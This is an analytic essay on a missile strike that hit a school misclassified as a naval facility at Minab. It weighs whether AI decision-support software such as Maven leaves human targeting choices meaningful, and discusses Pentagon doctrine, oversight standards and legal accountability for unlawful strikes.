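The mistake was in classifying the building. The legal qualification was sound, because Guard naval bases are lawful targets as a class, and so was the identification, because the missiles struck the building in the file. But the MIDB entry described a use that had ended about ten years earlier. Under Article 52(2), the building's status depended on its use in "the circumstances ruling at the time". The presumption that a school is civilian in cases of doubt did not protect the building, because nobody deciding on the strike seems to have realised that it was a school.

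The file was easiest to correct in 2019, when the analyst noticed the changes. Updating MIDB then would probably have removed the building from consideration years before the war. The file could also have been corrected at each later review, with no deadline and no pressure from a commander.

The next opportunity came while staff were preparing the target list, when someone could have compared the entry with a recent image and searched for the site online. If that took half an hour per target, 20 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in 25 hours each, or about three working days. The half hour is a guess, and some sites would need much longer, but a check on this scale looks feasible when the attacker chooses when the war starts. American doctrine also provides for target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and disagreements about what a target is. The process is optional,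 but one former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Bloomberg reports that Centcom did vet targets before the war, though the vetting failed if it included the school.

A routine check against the no-strike list might not have helped, because MIDB is the national database for both no-strike lists and target lists, and a school it recorded as a naval facility would probably have been missing from the no-strike list. The civilian-harm team might have done better by starting with the site's surroundings instead of its database entry.

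The lawyer and the commander came later in the process and had less information. A file describing an active Guard facility would have given them little reason to object on legal grounds, but either could have asked when someone had last confirmed the building's use. The launch crews had almost no chance to notice the mistake, because a Tomahawk crew fires at a location far out of sight and, unlike the crew of a drone circling overhead, cannot see children arriving.

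### Whether software proposed the target

Bloomberg's sources say the site, still classified as a Guard facility, "was fed into Maven" with other potential targets and "ultimately emerged" as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The classification came from people and their database, so Maven doesn't seem to have found the building by mistaking a school for a base in a satellite image.

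The second phrase does not specify who or what made the recommendation. Maven may have scored the site on how much striking it would help cripple the Guard's navy, and placed it high on a list. Officers may equally have chosen it themselves and used Maven to store and pass on the file. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that when asked in March whether AI had a role, Hegseth's office referred questions to Centcom, which declined to comment.

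The change log that Palantir advertises for its targeting software might settle this. Investigators could check it to see when the site moved from candidate to recommended target, whose account made the change, whether a ranking was on the screen, and how long the file stayed open.

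## When a human choice is a human decision

If Maven's change log shows that an officer moved the Minab file onto the list of recommended targets, the Pentagon can truthfully say that a person chose the target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the general claim to a Senate committee in spring 2026: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas's CNN story *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* explains that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI.

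The argument behind Hegseth's claim is that a person makes the final selection, so a person decides. It is right about who acts last, but someone who signs for a parcel also acts last, without deciding what is in it. A decision to attack has to include the judgements that the law assigns to people: whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether a less harmful attack is feasible. The final selection includes them only under certain conditions:

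- The person could have chosen otherwise, so that refusing was a practical option and not just a button on the screen.
- The person had enough information and time to tell a lawful strike from an unlawful one.
- The person asked whether the strike was lawful, and not merely whether the file was complete or the score high enough.

These conditions don't always require long deliberation. A soldier under fire may have one second to shoot, but clearly still makes the decision. The soldier can see the man shooting, which is what makes him a target. An officer looking at a name and a score of 83 can't see what would make that person a target, so someone has to find out.

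### A commander, an officer and a planner

A commander who has two days and a full file can refuse the strike or send the file back, as commanders often do. There is time to ask when anyone last confirmed what the building is for, and a military lawyer will ask whether the strike is lawful even if the commander doesn't. The main weakness is that the file may be wrong. At Minab it described a naval facility, and two days of reading would not have revealed the error unless the reader had looked for evidence elsewhere. A commander who carefully weighs a false file has still made a decision, though a mistaken one, and the legal question is whether the commander should have discovered the mistake.

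An officer who approves 40 files an hour has 90 seconds for each. The officer may be allowed to refuse but find it difficult, for example if approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, or if superiors are shouting for more targets, as one of Abraham's sources described. A very low rejection rate could mean that the officer has stopped judging or that the files are excellent. Adding some known errors to the queue and checking whether the officer catches them would help distinguish the two.

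Whether 90 seconds is enough depends on what the officer has to find out. It may be plenty for a tank in open desert, if the image is recent and nobody else is nearby, but it is far too little to find out what a man does for an armed group. The officer will probably answer an easier question instead, such as whether the man's name and address match. So in the same amount of time, an officer may decide about the tank but only confirm what the software has proposed about the man.

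The planner who set the cut-off may have had months to decide, with legal advice and measured error rates. The planner could have chosen 85 instead of 75, and may have thought hard about how much doubt the law allows. The planner decided roughly how many civilians would be on the list, but never saw a name and so couldn't resolve the doubt about any one person.

The planner and the officer can also each rely on the other to establish whether a particular man is a fighter, so that neither does. The planner accepts a low cut-off because an officer will check every name, and the officer checks quickly because every name has already passed the cut-off. Each would be acting reasonably if the other did what they assumed. The argument from final selection doesn't reveal this problem because people made every choice. Witnesses before Congress in September 2026 made the related point that human approval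 may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Commanders have always relied on their staff

A strong reply to these arguments is that commanders have always chosen among options other people prepared, so if choosing from a prepared list isn't deciding, hardly any general has ever decided anything. A general who approved a bombing plan in 1944 had seldom studied the reconnaissance photographs. He read a summary by officers who had left out some options, favoured others, and knew what he wanted to hear.

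This reply defeats the claim that a choice is meaningless when others have prepared it. The bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade also supports the reply, since people prepared the file that led NATO to strike the building. Gary Corn, a lawyer who once worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that AI is only as good as its data, and that the same is true of humans. (He is not the Geoffrey Corn who wrote about levels of proof.) Whether the intelligence comes through AI or people, the commander or the commander's advisers have to know its source.

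AI does change the speed of targeting. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said that the ability to gather and analyse data had partly limited the pace of American operations in Afghanistan around 2010. His command later built a system that could strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. The old limit was an unintended safeguard, because a commander whose staff need a day to prepare each target has that time to think about the previous one.

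Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, rejects the idea that Maven rushes its users. In a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, he called the faster pace a "consequence of the increased efficiency". That is a fair description of the software, but when it saves an army eight hours of staff work, commanders choose whether to use them for more strikes or more checking. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) concludes that an attacker who creates time pressure by choosing a fast method can't legally use that pressure to excuse skipped precautions. Some haste is excusable when a launcher is about to fire, but not when the attacker is trying to meet a daily quota.

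A model that mistakes cranes for launchers will do so wherever similar cranes stand, whereas a careless analyst's mistakes affect only the files they handle, and their colleagues have different blind spots. In a 2024 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Zhou and Greipl warn that one error can also spread through a planning process when several systems build on each other's results. However, engineers who find a repeated error can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a large group of analysts.

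The most important difference may be whether anyone can question whoever prepared the options. A commander can ask an analyst how she knows a truck is a launcher, and can hear her hesitate. The analyst can also speak up without being asked, as one did on the night of the Belgrade bombing. Software can list its sources, and a language model can produce a fluent explanation, but the explanation may not describe how the system arrived at a target's score.

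An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a scenario that tests this point. At 2.47 a.m. a commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to respond, and the legal officer gets 30 of them. An allied intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements, but the commander has never met anyone in it. No procedure covers the situation, so the commander radios the legal officer to ask whose targeting standard applies, then radios the allied cell to check the intelligence.

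In that scene, the commander finds people to question. If software alone had compiled the sixteen hours of observation, there might have been nobody to call. But an allied cell that doesn't answer its radio is no better than software, and may be worse than software that displays its evidence. The staff-work reply is therefore strongest when a commander can challenge what the staff have prepared and get an answer in time, which fits the commander with two days much better than the officer with 90 seconds.

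### Which standard the choice has to meet

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. It governs weapons, and it is less clear how far it covers software that proposes targets for other weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that regulators should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

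Allies use similar wording. The Cove lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and notes that a wider British policy document also uses "meaningful human control". In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

"Meaningful" is hardly more exact than "appropriate". But the appropriate amount of judgement could be very small if speed matters enough, while meaningful control implies a minimum however much speed matters. Human Rights Watch makes "meaningful" somewhat more specific for decision-support systems by asking that their speed and scale stay within what their users can mentally handle.

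Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that American practice already comes close to this standard, though in a disjointed way, and that officials should stop using the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase's meaning depends on which task the loop refers to. In his example of adaptive cruise control, a driver who steers and sets the speed is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only supervises the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The phrase also sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, so someone who approves a strike without opening the file is as much in the loop as someone who spends an hour on it.

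Existing law already uses the standard of the reasonable commander, which covers trust in a tool as well as the weighing of civilian harm. Gary Corn expected the Minab investigation to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence "and by extension any AI system" behind it. This test has the advantage of adapting to new tools. Shoker and Dorsey point out in *Testing the Limits* that technology can raise the legal standard by making further precautions feasible, so a commander whose software can find every clinic in a district has less excuse for missing one.

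The same flexibility could also weaken the test. If every commander relies on a tool, relying on it will start to look reasonable whether or not anyone has measured its errors. Human Rights Watch fears that states will gradually accept probabilities in place of legal judgement in this way.

The ICRC's position is that software may inform a legal judgement but not replace it. To put this into practice, Zhou and Greipl suggest that users should be able to check an output against data from another source and have enough time to question it. They say armed forces might limit a system to clearly defined tasks, and should be especially careful with systems that recommend courses of action or predict how dangerous someone is.

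These standards lead to different conclusions about the officer who approves 40 names an hour. The Pentagon could call that level of judgement appropriate without contradicting its directive. The officer almost certainly lacks meaningful control as Human Rights Watch understands it. Under the ICRC's approach, the result depends on whether somebody has independent evidence about each man. Under the reasonable commander test, it depends on what the officer and their superiors knew about the tool's errors. The last two standards have the advantage of relying on facts that an investigator could check.

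### The April 2026 doctrine and the overdue directive

In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, the Pentagon foresees a shift from current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. The Pentagon also says there that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

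Those passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they are a forecast and not permission to use such systems now. "Actions" is also vague, since it could mean pointing a satellite at a road or launching a missile. Still, the change would matter a great deal for the argument from final selection. A person who must approve a strike can prevent it by doing nothing, but if the person only monitors the system, the strike goes ahead unless they notice a problem and intervene in time.

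The same document warns the armed forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says that AI-assisted decisions need clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. A Joint Staff spokesperson quoted by NDTV said the revision was the result of several years' work and that reducing civilian harm was one of its main themes, alongside AI.

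An updated Directive 3000.09 might have included ethical guidelines. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In early December, the public text was still the January 2023 version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

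Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued in July that the Pentagon needed to update its definitions because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Senator Ruben Gallego had already written to Hegseth about the risk that a hurried revision would shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that his letter also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

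Meanwhile the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Its target date for first operations is 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns the directive.

Congress may act first. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were working on a final version of the bill. The wording will matter, because a rule that guaranteed only final authority would let an officer approve 40 names an hour.

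### The Pentagon, Palantir and their critics

The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. The Pentagon's position is sound as a statement about responsibility but harder to accept as a description of every system, since Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

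Palantir says that its customers set the rules. When the BBC asked Mosley what would happen if commanders under time pressure ordered their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output, he answered that this was a question for the armed forces, who decide who may take which decision. It would be alarming if a software company decided that. But Palantir designs the screen, and an officer can check a target more easily if the evidence is one click away than if it is in another system, so the software can make even a sensible policy slow to follow.

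Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they meet conditions that include explainable systems, reliable data and meaningful human control. Shoker and Dorsey would also make states prove before deployment that such systems can operate within the law, though they don't ask for a moratorium. They add that the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties is poor. Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, or about 13 for every 100 targets that American forces say they struck in roughly the same period. That ratio can't show whether AI raised or lowered the toll, because nobody knows how many civilians the same campaign would have killed without it.

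The word "basis" would make a moratorium hard to apply. The IDF says its analysts must examine each target independently, so it could claim that AI is never the basis for its decisions. Critics would point to the 20-second reviews, and the two sides would again argue about what reviewers do. A broad moratorium might also cover tools that find schools and hospitals. Human Rights Watch could reply that armies could use those tools to protect civilians without using AI to choose whom to attack.

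Military lawyers disagree about whether the law needs to change. DiNapoli thinks it needs a firmer standard. Cox, who defended Israel's procedures in his reply to Elliott, has been sceptical of binding limits even on autonomous weapons. Gary Corn would judge reliance on AI by the ordinary test of reasonableness, though he criticises the Pentagon's haste, which he compares to sprinting with scissors. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, expects armed forces to need more legal experts at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it.

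Anthropic tried to use contracts to limit the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that humans should make the final decision to use force. According to The Cove, an executive order ended the company's federal contract on 27 February 2026. A federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay on 8 April. In June, NSPM-11 required agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. By October the Pentagon said it had stopped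 using all Anthropic products.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case that elected governments should decide how to fight, and that a supplier's veto could endanger troops during an operation. Shoker and Dorsey, by contrast, criticise Anthropic's limits as too narrow, because limits on fully autonomous weapons do not cover decision-support systems. Claude was part of Maven in the opening phase of the Iran war, and Anthropic's two limits did not rule that out. Amodei's condition about the final decision also relies on the argument from final selection.

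### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and customary law, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, no matter which officer made the mistake. Failing to take feasible precautions can be a violation even if nobody meant to harm civilians. But few courts can hear such a case against a powerful state, and the United States has not accepted responsibility for Minab.

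Commanders are responsible for the attacks they order. Under Articles 86 and 87, they can also be responsible for their subordinates' violations if they failed to act when they knew of them or had information that should have alerted them. A commander who relies on a program such as Maven is responsible for that choice and for what the officers using it do. The program itself isn't a subordinate, so the commander isn't responsible for it in the way they would be for a disobedient captain. A commander who learns that the officers approve 40 names an hour and reject none has been warned of possible violations.

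Operators are responsible for strikes they approve knowing that the target is a civilian. Their responsibility is harder to judge when they had 90 seconds to decide and their superiors had told them the tool was reliable. The Pentagon's formula mentions the operator before the chain of command, but it would be unjust for blame to fall mainly on the person with the least time and information.

Whoever sets a cut-off may also have the duty to take precautions. Those who approve a tool for use are further from the strike. Article 36 requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful, but it is disputed whether this covers software that only advises people. Zhou and Greipl think a review must include a decision-support system that is part of a weapon, and that states should consider reviewing other decision-support systems too, at least as good practice.

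A single review may not be enough. The Cove raises the question of whether a tool needs a new review when its supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. Maven's users switched from Claude to versions of ChatGPT and Grok within months, and a reviewer who had examined Claude would have learned little about the errors of the others. Shoker and Dorsey argue that testing should cover the whole arrangement, including the screen, the operators and the pace of work, because a model that does well in a laboratory may do badly when officers have seconds to respond.

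The Government Accountability Office looked at ten Pentagon AI projects and found uneven oversight. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI. Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the tool continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches these guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten of more than 300 is a small sample. But an official who approves a tool without arranging to monitor it can't know whether it still works as it did in testing.

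### Intent, and the records that could help prove it

Criminal responsibility usually requires more than a mistake. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime, and an officer who honestly took a civilian for a fighter generally lacks that intent. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case in 2003 that recklessness was enough, but a prosecutor must still show that the officer was aware of the risk and ignored it.

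A machine's score makes this harder to prove. An officer who approved a strike on a man with a score of 94 can say that the system gave a 94 percent probability that the man was a legitimate target. A prosecutor would then need to show that the score wasn't a calibrated probability and that the officer knew it.

A case against a planner could be easier to prove in at least one respect. In the invented territory with a million people, lowering the cut-off added 19,400 civilians and 1,500 members of the armed group to the list. A planner who had seen those figures would know that most of the new names were civilians, but could answer that reviewers were supposed to remove them. That defence would be much weaker if the planner knew from tests that reviewers caught only half, which would leave about 9,700 of the added civilians on the list. Courts have little experience with someone who knew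 that many people on a list were civilians but not which ones.

It is also possible that nobody had the required intent. An engineer may know the error rate, a planner the cut-off and an officer the target's name, while none of them knows enough to see that the strike is probably unlawful. This is one form of what Human Rights Watch calls an accountability gap. The state would still be responsible, but there might be no individual to convict.

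Better records would narrow the gap. The Cove proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the data's origin, and that the commander acknowledge each one before approving. A record made after the strike would preserve these details and the evidence used to verify the target. For ranked options and cut-offs, investigators would also need to know what the screen showed and in what order, which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, how often that reviewer rejected proposals, and who changed the cut-off and why. Software can log most of this without using any of the officer's 90 seconds.

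Logs record what people did, not what they thought. An officer who knows the system times each review can leave a file open while doing something else. Armed forces will also keep most of the logs secret, so the logs would help military investigators and courts more than the public, unless governments gave an independent body access.

Some written answers would reveal more about an officer's reasoning than a log could. The Cove suggests five questions for the legal officer to ask before a strike, including whether the evidence shows the target to be lawful "independent of the AI" and what the commander would ask if given ten more seconds. If the commander replies, "Is anyone still in the warehouse?", the record shows that the commander knew about the doubt, and investigators can find out whether there was time to resolve it.
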